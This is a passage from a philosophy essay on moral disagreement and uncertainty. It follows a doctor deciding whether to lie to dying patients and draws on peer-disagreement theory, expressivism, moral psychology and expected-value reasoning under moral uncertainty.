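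Dworkin applies this to sceptics too. If nothing is ever wrong, then the colleague does nothing wrong when he lies to patients, and that sounds like a moral opinion. Dworkin concludes that a sceptic needs moral arguments for it, not just metaphysical ones. An error theorist has a good answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares denying moral beliefs to denying astrological ones, which isn't astrology. Mackie can deny that the lie is wrong without adding that the colleague has a right to tell it, so the colleague can't cite Mackie as permission.

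Sparks challenges the claim that only values support values. He thinks that ordinary facts justify moral beliefs all the time. For example, seeing that an old man has collapsed in pain justifies you in thinking that you ought to help him. Many philosophers insist that you are also assuming that one ought to help people in pain. Sparks replies that evidence can justify a conclusion without guaranteeing it, and that if every inference needed an extra premise linking the evidence to the conclusion, we could never infer anything.

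He borrows the second point from a dialogue by Lewis Carroll. A tortoise accepts two premises, A and B, but not the conclusion Z that follows from them. Achilles asks him to accept a third premise, "if A and B are true, then Z is true". The tortoise agrees, but still doesn't accept Z. So Achilles needs a fourth premise, "if A, B and the third premise are true, then Z is true", and then a fifth, without end. At some point a reasoner has to draw the conclusion without adding another premise.

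If Sparks is right, Ana can start from the fact that a lie would leave a patient planning for a year he won't live to see, and move directly to the belief that she shouldn't tell it. This would end the regress without a self-evident principle. But her colleague moves just as directly from the fact that the truth would terrify the patient to the belief that he shouldn't hear it. Neither has made a logical error, so to decide between their inferences they will have to discuss whether a patient's plans matter more than his peace of mind, which is a question about value. Dworkin may therefore be wrong about how a single moral belief can be justified, but he seems right that most disputes over fundamental values have to proceed through further argument about value.

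Such arguments needn't be wishful thinking. Lewens (2025) points out in *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science* that making a good ethical case is more disciplined than saying what one wishes were true. It also takes more than naming a value. Someone who cites "human health" to defend testing a vaccine on animals also has to say how urgently people need the vaccine and how little the animals are likely to suffer. Similarly, Ana has to say what a lie takes from this patient, such as the chance to refuse a treatment that can't save him.

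One sign that her case has this discipline is that it sometimes requires her to do something she would rather not do, such as admit a mistake to a patient who would never have found out. A case like that isn't merely a record of what she likes. If her values always support whatever she was going to do anyway, she should be suspicious. But her colleague's case may also be disciplined. Dworkin would say that the two must keep arguing, and that no neutral position exists from which anyone could judge between them.

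### A glimmer of something better

People usually come to love music by listening to it, not because of an argument. In *Aspiration*, another episode of their podcast, Callard and Hanson discuss whether it can be reasonable to acquire a value this way. Callard uses "aspiration" for the process of coming to value something new for its own sake, when the person plays a part in the change. She distinguishes it from learning to enjoy exercise in order to be healthy, which serves a value the person already has, and from ambition, in which a person already values a goal but finds it hard to reach.

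An aspiring music lover starts with a faint sense that there is something worth hearing. Callard thinks such a person works at liking music over time, by attending to whatever is good in it, rather than only listening and hoping to like it. At first she can't fully say why music is worth the effort, because she would have to appreciate it already to know. In her 2018 book *Aspiration*, Callard calls this early, incomplete reason "proleptic", meaning that it anticipates a better reason that the person doesn't yet grasp.

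Hanson suspects that such people learn only about values they had all along. If a man tries mushrooms for the first time and likes them, he would have liked them twelve years earlier too. Callard compares this to saying that a student who learns how to double the area of a square has merely discovered that she was always the sort of person who would think so. It is more natural to say that she has learned some geometry. The comparison is fair if there is something about value to learn, but Hanson could accept it for geometry and deny it for mushrooms. (Aspiration resembles Lewis's imaginative acquaintance, but Callard thinks it reveals a value that was already there.)

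Ana's colleague could aspire to honesty. Suppose he notices that her patients talk to their families differently in their last weeks, and suspects that he is missing something. He tells one patient the truth, stays to talk, and pays attention to what happens. If the attempt succeeds, he should eventually be able to describe what is good about such a conversation in terms he wouldn't have understood before. Callard regards this ability as a sign that someone has come to value something. If the attempt fails, he will keep repeating Ana's phrases without seeing anything in them.

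Callard admits that aspiration can become pathological, as when someone is so determined to love a person or a subject that he keeps trying long after he has stopped making progress. Indoctrination is a harder case because the recruit does come to hold the new value. Like an aspirant, a recruit to a sect starts with a faint sense that something is valuable, trusts people who seem to see more than he does, and tries hard to see it too. A year later he can speak eloquently about what outsiders are missing. To him, the experience may feel exactly like learning to hear what is good in a string quartet.

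The recruit may not have been passive. Hanson notes that people can choose films or friends because they expect these to change their values, and the recruit may have chosen the sect for the same reason. He may also have worked harder at it than most people work at music. So Callard's distinction between changing one's mind by one's own agency and swallowing a pill that changes it doesn't help much here.

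The differences are easier to see in how others treat him. A music student can decide that a composer is overrated and stay in the class, whereas a sect may treat any loss of enthusiasm as the recruit's own failure. A student who has learned something should also notice things that people without her taste can check, such as a repeated theme or a wrong note. If being honest has helped the colleague understand his patients better, he should get better at predicting which of them have misunderstood their treatment. These signs aren't conclusive, since a clever sect could train its members to notice real things too, but they are better evidence than how sure he feels.

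Callard describes a feature of aspiration that makes the danger hard to avoid completely. She already knows what her keys look like when she looks for them, but when she reads the philosopher Michel Foucault, she expects to have to relearn what a good idea is, partly from him. Someone who never lets a teacher change her standards can learn only what she can recognise by her present ones, but someone who does can no longer use the old standards to check the teacher. Hanson's advice to hold most things fixed helps here. The colleague can let Ana change his idea of a good consultation while still checking, by standards he had before he met her, whether his patients understand their treatment and can sleep.

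## Deciding how confident to be

Suppose that after all this testing Ana has a credence of 0.9 that honesty is good in itself. Her colleague, who has read the same arguments and treated the same kinds of patients, has a credence of 0.3. How far should she move her credence towards his?

### Splitting the difference

If Ana thinks his judgement is exactly as good as hers, she could average the two credences and settle on 0.6.

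She could also average in terms of odds. A credence of 0.9 means odds of 0.9 to 0.1, or 9. His credence of 0.3 means odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. Averaging the logarithms of the odds amounts to multiplying the odds and taking the square root:

√(9 × 0.43) ≈ 1.96, and 1.96 / (1 + 1.96) ≈ 0.66

The two methods respond differently to new evidence. Suppose Ana and her colleague both learn something that is twice as likely if honesty is good in itself as if it isn't. This doubles each person's odds, so her credence rises to 0.95 and his to 0.46, and the ordinary average becomes 0.70. But if they had averaged first and then doubled the odds, they would have reached 0.75. The order shouldn't matter, since the evidence is the same. Averaging log-odds gives 0.80 in either order, but it also gives extreme opinions a lot of influence. If the colleague's credence before the new evidence had been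 0.001, the ordinary average at that point would have been 0.45, but the log-odds average would have been 0.09.

Both methods suit only people who have roughly the same evidence. Suppose another doctor, who trained abroad and has met different patients, gives honesty a credence of 0.8. Averaging would lower Ana's credence to 0.85, even though the doctor agrees with her. If their evidence is independent, and each would have started at 0.5, Ana should multiply the odds instead. Her odds of 9 to 1 multiplied by the doctor's 4 to 1 give 36 to 1, a credence of about 0.97. Ana and her colleague share a profession and a reading list, so averaging suits them better.

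### Is he an equal?

The philosopher Adam Elga argues that we should give equal weight to the views of anyone we had reason to think was as likely as we were to be right. Suppose you and a friend are equally good at judging horse races, and you disagree about which horse won. If you could reasonably be 70 per cent confident that you were right, then after a hundred such disagreements you would expect to have been right about seventy times and your friend about thirty. You would conclude that you are the better judge just from comparing her answers with yours. Elga thinks this would be absurd even if you really were the better judge.

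Thomas Kelly has defended a different view, that whoever assessed the evidence correctly may keep their original confidence. If the arguments do support honesty, Ana may stay near 0.9 and her colleague should move towards her. A good reasoner and a bad one plausibly aren't in the same position. But Ana can't follow this advice without deciding who reasoned correctly, and she and her colleague will probably each decide that they did.

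Elga's rule doesn't always require equal confidence in both views. Ana should ask what chance she would have given herself, before considering the question, of being right in a disagreement of this kind. Suppose two friends divide the bill for a modest dinner, and one says they owe $28 each while the other says $280. The first can be confident that the second has made a mistake, because even before doing the sum she would have expected an absurd answer to be wrong.

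Ana can apply the rule to a disagreement about a drug dose because she can look up how often her colleague has been right before, but she has no such record of how often he has been right about what is good. Elga considers a similar problem, in which two friends, Ann and Beth, disagree about abortion and are at opposite ends of the political spectrum. Ann also thinks Beth is wrong about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about it. Beth may be as clever and well informed as Ann, but Ann doesn't regard her as an equal on this question and needn't give their two views equal weight.

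A critic can say that Ann isn't entitled to assume she is right about souls and rights, since Beth disputes those views too. Elga replies that if Ann sets aside every view Beth disputes, she has no way left to judge how reliable Beth is about ethics. Beth may be good at mathematics, but Ann would need moral views to decide whether mathematicians are good judges of ethics. Elga concludes that his rule doesn't tell Ann what to do in such a deep disagreement.

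This helps Ana less than it helps Ann. She and her colleague agree that surgeons mustn't operate on competent adults who refuse, that doctors should keep secrets, and that poor patients deserve the same care as rich ones. Elga accepts that when two people agree about most related questions, each should give the other's view significant weight. The more Ana respects her colleague's judgement about everything else, the harder it is for her to dismiss his view about honesty.

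In *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008), Sarah McGrath draws a more sceptical conclusion from the lack of a neutral test. She calls a belief controversial if somebody denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that you are. She argues that such a belief isn't knowledge, and that many people's views on disputed moral questions are controversial in this sense. Elga holds that Ann needn't give ground unless she has reason to think that Beth is her equal, whereas McGrath holds that Ann lacks knowledge unless she has reason to think that Beth is more likely to be wrong. When nobody can test either person, Ann may have neither reason, so she could keep her view according to Elga but would lack knowledge according to McGrath.

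Elga's view also risks making it too easy to stay confident. The zealot who wants heretics punished can decide that his tolerant neighbour is wrong about God, sin and salvation, and so isn't his equal. Elga even allows that if someone has been wrong often enough about related questions, their disagreement should make you more confident. The zealot could therefore grow surer each time a tolerant person objected. Elga can reply that the zealot's other beliefs are at fault, not the rule, and that people should still listen to opposing arguments with an open mind. That is a reasonable defence of the rule, but if anyone with coherent views can use it to stay confident, Ana's use of it is no sign that she is right.

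Ana can guard against this by discounting her colleague's view only for reasons she would also count against her own. She may discount his because he is squeamish about patients who cry, but she should also discount hers because she has told hundreds of people terrible news and would hate to think she had hurt them for nothing. If she still thinks her judgement deserves twice the weight of his, she should settle on (2 × 0.9 + 0.3)/3, or 0.7. She can also treat the disagreement as a reason to investigate, for instance by asking him which patients changed his mind.

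### What a survey of philosophers can show

Ana could consult more people. The largest recent poll of philosophers is the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). They invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 took part. On metaethics, 62 per cent of those who answered accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26 per cent accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. In the 2009 survey, which covered a smaller group, the figures were 56 and 28 per cent.

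These numbers show that many serious philosophers still accept moral realism, but they don't mean that realism has a 62 per cent chance of being true. A large majority can be strong evidence when people judge independently. If 1,000 philosophers each had a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority would be right more than 99 per cent of the time if they judged independently, but only 55 per cent of the time if they all copied one equally reliable teacher. Philosophers fall somewhere in between, since they read the same books and train in the same departments. People who think that ethics has no answers may also be less likely to make a career of it.

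"Moral realism" also covers several views. When the survey offered more specific options, about 32 per cent favoured naturalist realism, 27 per cent non-naturalism, 21 per cent constructivism, 11 per cent expressivism and 5 per cent error theory. People who agree with Railton or with Enoch can both call themselves realists, but the two groups disagree about whether honesty would be good for a person whose fully informed self didn't want it. Answering these questions would not show whether honesty is good.

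Ana can still use the survey to check whether her credences fit together. If "good in itself" means good whatever anyone thinks or wants, she can't be more confident that honesty is good in itself than she is in realism, the view that some value claims are true in that way. Suppose the disagreement among philosophers persuades her to give realism a credence of 0.6. If she would be 0.9 confident in the claim about honesty given realism, her credence in that claim should be 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. She might remain much more confident that honesty is good in some weaker sense, such as being what she would still value after careful reflection. Someone who says she is 90 per cent sure that something is good should therefore say which sense of "good" she means.

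### Where reflection might lead

A poll records only what people think now. Agreement on values would count for more if people who started with different ones reached it as they learned more and reasoned better. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse about humanity's long-term future, asks whether this is likely. They look for a convergence that is widespread, accurate and motivating, because people could agree on the wrong values, or find the right ones and not act on them.

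They think present agreement tells us little. Nearly everyone wants health and wealth, but these help people achieve almost any aim. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters can support the same hospitals as someone who thinks what matters is getting what one wants. If each had the power to pursue their aim much further, they might want very different worlds. The first might favour constant bliss in which people had hardly any wants left.

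Agreement about honesty has the same weakness. Most doctors at Ana's hospital may support honesty for Ben's reason, that it gets patients to take their medicine, so Ana can't count on them to agree with her about a dying patient who would never discover a lie.

People also have practical reasons to agree with those around them. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, which is another reason for caution. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles a small difference in direction will have put them far apart.

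Moral progress is weaker evidence than it may seem. Attitudes to slavery, democracy and the status of women have improved over the last few centuries, but the people who call these changes improvements got their values from the same history, so they would naturally approve of where it led. Liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies, or because countries that wanted to trade with one another had reason to conform. Abolishing slavery could still be progress if these explanations are right, since the case against slavery doesn't depend on how people came to accept it. But the explanations make it unsafe to assume that whatever changed people's minds will keep leading them to the truth. For example, many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting, and animals such as chickens can't protest.

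According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, people are more likely to come to the same correct moral beliefs if moral realism is true, but those beliefs might seem so strange that few would act on them, and some people might avoid learning them. If what is good instead depends on what each person would value after reflecting in her own way, people could reflect without making any mistakes and still reach different conclusions. They would have to choose how much weight to give their first intuitions, how much to care about simplicity, and how far to let reflection change them. Two people who both came to believe that only pleasure matters could still disagree about which experiences are most pleasant.

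Agreement can be weak evidence that a value is objectively good. Suppose Ana thinks that reflective people would come to agree on honesty with probability 0.9 if it is good in itself. If it isn't, she thinks they would still agree with probability 0.8, because they share a human nature and need to cooperate. By the formula she used for her upbringing, learning that they did agree would raise her credence that honesty is good in itself from 0.5 to only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.53.

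Agreement between creatures that had less in common would be stronger evidence. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest asking whether aliens and AI systems would converge on the same values as humans. If they did, human psychology couldn't explain the agreement. Honesty would still be a poor test case, because any creatures that meet repeatedly and need one another's information have reason to encourage it. Convergence on a value that didn't help them would be better evidence. A failure to converge wouldn't refute realism, since some truths may be very hard to find.

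### What is there to doubt?

If Ana's claim that honesty is good in itself states a belief, a credence of 0.7 means she isn't sure the belief is true. But expressivists think the claim expresses an attitude, and it isn't obvious how someone can be 70 per cent sure of an attitude.

Michael Smith developed this problem in 2002, in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation*. He observes that judgements about value vary in three ways. Certitude is how confident a person is in the judgement, importance is how good or bad she takes the thing to be, and robustness is how well her confidence would survive new information. Ana may be almost sure that a small lie about a colleague's haircut is slightly wrong, and only half sure that eating meat is very wrong. Her confidence about meat may also be fragile, because she has read only one book about it. Smith argues that desires seem to vary in only two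 ways, in strength and in stability over time. If the strength of Ana's desire to be honest is the importance she gives honesty, and its stability is the robustness of her judgement, then the desire has no third feature that could be her certitude.

An expressivist could appeal to desires about desires. Perhaps certitude is how strongly Ana wants to want to be honest, and importance is how strong she wants that desire to be honest to be. Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, explains why Smith rejects this. We could just as well swap the two roles. The proposal also gets motivation wrong, since a strong desire to have some desire would always beat a weaker one. In fact, a small chance that something is terribly wrong sometimes, but not always, moves us more than near certainty that something else is slightly wrong.

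Lenman thinks that expressivists can find the missing structure by imagining an improved Ana who is fully informed and very clever. Certitude is then how confident Ana is that her improved self would want her to be honest, and importance is how strongly her improved self would want it. These can vary independently. Ana can be sure that her improved self would mildly prefer her to stop telling white lies, but have little idea whether that self would be horrified by her eating meat. *Attitudinal Ambivalence* considers another possible source of structure, which is having two contrary emotions about the same thing. Spinoza called this "vacillation".

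Ridge (2018), in *Normative certitude for expressivists*, objects that Lenman's account requires too much thought, since people can be unsure about right and wrong without having any opinion about what a better version of themselves would want. Ridge also rejects his own earlier view, which explained certitude by how strongly a person's moral judgements motivate her compared with her other desires. If that were right, falling in love would make her less sure of all her moral views, because her new desires would make the motivation behind those views relatively weaker.

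Ridge proposes that expressivists borrow the standard account of credence, on which a person's confidence shows in what she would be willing to stake on a claim. The stake needn't be money, so we can ask what Ana would risk losing if honesty turned out not to matter. Her answer depends on how all of her attitudes work together, so we don't have to look for certitude inside a single desire. But it is hard to say how anyone could win a bet on a fundamental value, since no later event would settle it. Ridge notes that the philosopher James Dreier has raised this problem against both realists and expressivists. It therefore doesn't favour realism, but it does mean that Ana's 0.7 is less well grounded than a 0.7 chance of rain.

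### Thinking that you might be wrong

Even if expressivists can explain degrees of confidence, they must also explain the thought "I might be mistaken". On Blackburn's account, Ana admires qualities such as being well informed, sensitive, imaginative and coherent. She knows that people who lack them form bad opinions, and that she may lack them too. When she worries that she is wrong about honesty, she is worrying that she would change her mind if she improved in these ways.

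This makes sense of most everyday doubts. In *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), Andy Egan argues that it fails for the deepest ones. Applied to Ana, his argument goes as follows:

1. If Blackburn is right, for Ana to be mistaken about honesty is for her to hold a view that she would give up after improvements she approves of.
2. Suppose that her commitment to honesty is so deep that no such improvement would remove it.
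3. Then she can't coherently think that her commitment is mistaken, because that would mean thinking that improvement would remove it after all.
4. Her colleague may be just as deeply committed to kind lies, so that no improvement would change his mind either.
5. But Ana disagrees with him, so she can still think that his commitment is mistaken.

Ana would then know, without examining any evidence, that she is safe from a kind of mistake that other people can make, though she has done nothing to earn this advantage. Gamester (2021) recounts in *Fallibility without Facts* that Egan turns Blackburn's own words against him and calls this result "unpardonably smug". A realist doesn't have this problem, because she thinks there is a fact about honesty that she could miss no matter how much she improved.

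Blackburn replied in 2009 that replacing a false belief with a true one is an improvement. A false belief therefore can't survive every possible improvement, whether it belongs to Ana or to her colleague, which removes the difference between them. But Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, points out that this reply makes the explanation circular, because Blackburn was supposed to explain error in terms of improvement and now relies on error to say what counts as an improvement. It also seems coherent for Ana to say, "Even if I kept this belief after becoming fully informed, sensitive and imaginative, it might still be wrong."

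Beddor offers what is probably the best expressivist answer so far. He starts with the word "might", which works the same way in ethics as elsewhere. When Ana says that it might be raining, she expresses some credence that it is raining, rather than describing anyone's information. Likewise, when she says "I believe that honesty is good, but I might be mistaken", she reports a belief and expresses some credence that honesty isn't good. She doesn't have to be thinking about an improved self. She can also have some credence that honesty isn't good on the supposition that her belief would survive every improvement, which is the doubt Blackburn couldn't explain.

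Beddor must then explain what a moral credence is without appealing to moral facts. He follows Gibbard in treating moral judgements as plans, and suggests that thinking a lie is wrong means planning to blame people for telling it. Certitude is how firm the plan is, and importance is how severe the blame is. Ana can firmly plan to blame someone mildly, or tentatively plan to blame him severely, so the account has the two dimensions Smith asked for. Plans also resemble beliefs in ways that desires don't. It is incoherent to plan to spend the afternoon at the library and also plan to stay at home, though someone can want to do both.

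This answers Egan's charge that Ana couldn't express a doubt about her deepest commitments, but it is less clear whether it captures what she is doubting. Beddor compares her to someone who knows every relevant fact about careers in surgery and philosophy and is still torn between them. A realist will say that being torn is different from suspecting that one has missed something. If Ana's plan to blame liars is not quite firm, she hesitates somewhat, but no fact about honesty could show that her hesitation was justified.

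Two other replies address the smugness. In *Gibbardian Humility* (2014), Lenman argues that we can reduce the worry by considering what kind of vice smugness is. We might say, for instance, that a smug person doesn't listen to others or re-examine her views. An expressivist who does both then isn't smug, whatever her theory of error implies. Gamester instead appeals to indeterminacy. When two reasonable outlooks disagree about something fundamental, there may be no definite answer about which is correct. If Ana's and her colleague's outlooks are both reasonable, that would put them on an equal footing, but she would have to stop saying that he is definitely missing something.

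### Feeling certain

People often say they just know some things are wrong, and the feeling can be overwhelming. The psychologist Linda Skitka measures what she calls moral conviction by asking people, usually on a five-point scale, how much their position on an issue reflects their core moral beliefs and sense of right and wrong. She separately asks how extreme, important and certain their attitude is. *Moral Conviction* (2005), by Skitka, Bauman and Sargis, reports four such studies. With extremity, importance and certainty held constant, people with more moral conviction preferred to keep a greater social and physical distance from anyone who disagreed with them. In groups with people on both sides of an issue, moral conviction also went with less goodwill and more difficulty agreeing on a procedure for resolving the dispute.

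Moral conviction also makes people harder to sway. In *Opposing Torture* (2012), Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka put people who opposed torture into what seemed to be a group discussion where the others supported it. Those with stronger moral conviction conformed less. Their resistance is admirable if they were right about torture, but the same resistance would protect a mistaken conviction. Skitka's research finds strong moral convictions on both the left and the right. Since people with opposing convictions can't all be right, the strength of a conviction is a poor guide to whether it is correct.

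Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley tested more directly whether people think morality is objective. In *The Psychology of Meta-Ethics* (2008), they gave students statements about scientific facts, ethics, social conventions and taste. Students first said whether they agreed with each statement, and whether it was true, false or an opinion. Later, the researchers told them that somebody had disagreed and offered four responses: the other person was surely mistaken, possibly neither of them was mistaken, the student might be mistaken, or something else. The first and third responses imply that there is a correct answer.

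On average, students considered ethical statements nearly as objective as scientific ones and much more objective than conventions or tastes. But their answers varied widely between ethical issues. They usually treated the wrongness of robbing a bank to pay for a holiday as objective, but treated the permissibility of early abortion or assisted dying as a matter of opinion, even when they had firm views about it.

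Later studies looked for the causes of these differences. In 2012, Goodwin and Darley found that people treated a moral belief as more objective when they thought more people shared it. People also treated beliefs about bad actions as more objective than beliefs about good ones. It can be reasonable to take agreement as a sign that a belief is true, but whether a question has a correct answer doesn't depend on how many people agree about it. For example, there is a fact about whether life exists elsewhere in our galaxy, even though nobody knows the answer.

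In *Folk Moral Relativism*, Sarkissian and colleagues (2011) asked participants whether at least one of two people who judged an act differently must be wrong. One such act was stabbing a passer-by to test a new knife. Participants tended to say yes when both people came from their own culture. They were less inclined to say yes when one belonged to a remote tribe, and tended to say no when one was an extraterrestrial with a very different psychology. Someone who had only ever argued with her classmates might therefore seem to be an objectivist, even though she would give relativist answers about extraterrestrials.

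The purpose of a conversation can also affect whether people think a question has an objectively correct answer. Fisher, Knobe and colleagues (2017) paired people who disagreed about controversial issues and had them chat online, some to win the argument and others to learn from it. In *The Influence of Social Interaction on Intuitions of Objectivity and Subjectivity*, they report that those who argued to win were more likely to say afterwards that the question had an objectively correct answer, though the instructions can't have changed whether it did.

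Researchers also disagree about whether most people experience morality as objective. Someone who says her opponent is surely mistaken may mean only that she strongly disapproves. Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Wright designed a study to avoid such ambiguities, and reported in *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2020) that most of their participants denied that there were objective truths about most or all moral issues. Their result may not hold everywhere, but it weakens any argument that assumes morality seems objective to everyone.

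A realist can fairly say that we trust other appearances until we have reason not to, so Ana's feeling that honesty is good whatever anyone thinks may be some evidence that it is. But the feeling seems to vary with how many people agree, who is disagreeing and whether someone is trying to win, and people on both sides of a dispute can have it. To decide how much weight to give it, Ana could use Hanson's test and look at how her values have changed before. If she has changed her mind, for reasons she still thinks are good, on three in ten of the moral questions on which she once felt just as certain, the feeling alone shouldn't raise her confidence above about 0.7. Her colleague should do the same for his certainty about kind lies.

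## Acting with conviction while in doubt

Suppose talking to her colleague has left Ana with a credence of 0.7 that honesty is good in itself. She still refuses, without reconsidering, when a patient's son begs her to lie about his father's scan. A junior doctor has a credence of 0.95, but he gives in whenever a family pleads with him. He is more confident than Ana but has less conviction. Conviction without much confidence isn't necessarily a fault, but Ana needs some account of why 0.7 is enough to act on.

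### Weighing the rival views

Suppose Ana's other 0.3 goes to the view that only patients' welfare matters. A frightened man asks her about his scan. On the honesty view, telling him the truth is worth 10 and a comforting lie is worth 0. On the welfare view, the truth is worth 0 and the lie is worth 20. She can work out an expected worth for each, just as she would an expected utility, by weighting each view's figure by her credence in that view:

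truth: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

lie: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 20 = 6

So she should tell the truth. If the lie were worth 30 on the welfare view, its expected worth would be 9 and she should lie, even though she would still think the honesty view more likely to be right. She should lie whenever its worth on the welfare view is above about 23.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend this method in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) for cases where the views share a scale. They argue that we should treat moral uncertainty like other uncertainty, including uncertainty about necessary truths. Someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of pi should pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is a 7. People also can't always tell whether their uncertainty is moral or factual. In one of the book's examples, Sophie is sure that she shouldn't eat any animal that is a person, but isn't sure whether chickens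 are persons. It would be strange if she had to find out whether her doubt was about chickens' minds or about the moral idea of a person before she could decide what to eat.

Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, reply that what Ana ought to do depends on what is right, not on her credences about it. That may be true in one sense of "ought", but the patient is waiting for an answer, and Ana can't base it on a moral truth she doesn't know.

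A simpler rule is for Ana to act on whichever view she believes most. She would then tell the truth however large the welfare view's stakes were. But the result depends on how she divides up her views. Suppose she realises that her honesty view was really three views, and gives 0.25 to "never mislead a patient", 0.25 to "answer every question fully" and 0.2 to "volunteer bad news unasked". The welfare view, at 0.3, is now the one she believes most, so under this rule she would lie, even though lying is wrong on all three honesty views and she has learned nothing in its favour. She could avoid this by choosing the option most likely to be right, which is still telling the truth, but that also ignores how much is at stake.

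Both rules also miss compromises. Ana could sit down with the man, ask what he wants to know, and answer only that. Suppose this is worth 8 on the honesty view and 12 on the welfare view. Its expected worth is 9.2, which is higher than that of either the truth or the lie, although neither view ranks it first. MacAskill and colleagues describe a similar choice, in which Susan isn't sure whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters. Two of her options are each right on one view and extremely wrong on the other, and a third is slightly wrong on both. They think she should take the third, even though she is certain that it is wrong. People who insure their houses do something similar. If the house doesn't burn down, they would have done better with no insurance, and if it does, they would have done better with more.

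Doubts about whether anything is good at all may matter less to the decision than one would expect. A view on which every option is equally good adds the same amount to each, so it can't change their order. If we treat error theory in this way, Ana can take Mackie seriously without gaining any reason to lie. (Someone could object that error theory gives the options no worth at all, rather than equal worth, and then it isn't clear how to include it in the sum.)

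### Where the numbers come from

The zero and the unit on each view's scale are arbitrary, as they were for Ana's utilities for drinks. Doubling every number on the welfare view doesn't change what that view recommends, but it raises the lie's expected worth from 6 to 12. If nothing fixes the size of one view's unit relative to the other's, the calculation is meaningless. MacAskill and colleagues report that Parfit called this problem "fatal".

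They reply that some views do share a scale, because they agree about part of what matters. If two people agree completely about the value of human welfare and disagree only about whether animals count, we can use human welfare to compare their views. Ana's views might be related in the same way. Suppose that on both views the man's peace of mind is worth 20, and that on the honesty view deceiving him also counts 30 against the lie. Then the truth is better by 10 on the honesty view and the lie is better by 20 on the welfare view, the numbers she started with.

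When views share no common scale, MacAskill and colleagues propose giving them "equal say" by rescaling each view's numbers so that every view has the same spread. This is usually done by subtracting the view's average from each number and dividing by the standard deviation.

| | Truth | Comforting lie | Gentle answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty view | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Welfare view | 0 | 20 | 12 |
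| Honesty view, rescaled | 0.93 | −1.39 | 0.46 |
| Welfare view, rescaled | −1.30 | 1.14 | 0.16 |
| Expected worth after rescaling | 0.26 | −0.63 | 0.37 |

Doubling the welfare view's numbers would now make no difference, and the gentle answer still wins. (MacAskill and colleagues would measure the spread over all the options a view could judge, not just these three, so the figures are only an illustration.)

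The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objects that we owe fairness to people, not to theories. MacAskill and colleagues agree that giving each view equal say does not show how much is at stake on each. They recommend it only where there is no fact about how much is at stake, because any other choice of units would then favour one view for no reason. This is sensible, but it means Ana has to decide whether her views are comparable before she knows which method to use.

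Some views only rank options, without any distances between them. For these, MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda rule, a voting method that gives an option one point for each option it beats. If both of Ana's views were like this, the truth would get 0.7 × 2, or 1.4 points, the gentle answer 1 and the lie 0.6. The truth now beats the gentle answer, so the choice of method matters. But the lie comes last under all three methods, and she can be more confident in that result than in any of the numbers.

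### Tiny credences in enormous stakes

Suppose Ana has a credence of 0.001 in the view that a comforting lie would save a dying man's soul, and that this would be worth 10,000. That possibility adds 10 to the lie's expected worth, which is more than the truth's total of 7. If saving his soul were infinitely valuable, any credence above zero would be enough to favor the lie. Philosophers call this the problem of fanaticism.

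The problem can also favour honesty. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99 per cent sure that he should maximise welfare, and gives 1 per cent credence to the absolutist view that lying is never permissible. If a lie is infinitely bad on the absolutist view, its expected worth is minus infinity, so Doug must let the ten die. But he should also give some credence to a view on which failing to save them is infinitely bad. Both options could then be infinitely bad, so the method can't rank them.

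Doug could avoid the problem by giving absolutism a credence of zero. MacAskill and colleagues reject this, because he would have to be certain that no argument or evidence could ever make absolutism more likely. Their main reply is that the same problem arises without moral uncertainty, for example for someone who thinks there is a tiny chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven. Nobody has a fully satisfactory solution to such cases, but they expect that whatever solves them will also work for moral uncertainty.

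MacAskill and colleagues also suggest that Doug may be comparing the views wrongly. Perhaps absolutism only ranks lying below everything else, without making it infinitely worse, in which case the Borda rule applies and a 1 per cent credence has little influence. Or perhaps the two views agree about how bad a lie is, and absolutism differs by treating lives as almost worthless rather than lies as infinitely bad. They find this second comparison less natural, but calculate that Doug should lie if he gives it even a ninety-ninth of the credence he gives to absolutism.

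It is fair to say that fanaticism isn't a problem only for moral uncertainty, but Ana still doesn't know what to do about the man's soul. Until someone solves the general problem, she can at least check whether her decision depends on a view she finds almost impossible to believe. If it does, the arithmetic gives her little reason to change her mind. The welfare view, to which she gives 0.3, is different because she takes it seriously for reasons she can state.

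### When to stop inquiring

Ana could inquire further before acting, but inquiry takes time, and she has patients to see. Suppose she is considering spending five years building a clinic where doctors never mislead patients. The commitment is worth 10 if honesty is as good as she thinks and −10 if it isn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. If her credence that honesty is that good is 0.9, committing has an expected worth of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10, or 8. If she could find out for certain first, she would commit if honesty was that good and do nothing if it wasn't, which has an expected worth of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0, or 9. Certainty is therefore worth 1 to her, and she shouldn't seek it if the time, the money and the harm to patients misled in the meantime would add up to a loss of more than 1.

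No inquiry into values gives certainty. Suppose instead that she can ask an adviser who is right nine times in ten, whether or not honesty is good.

| Ana's credence | Expected worth of committing now | Most she should pay for certainty | Most she should pay for the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

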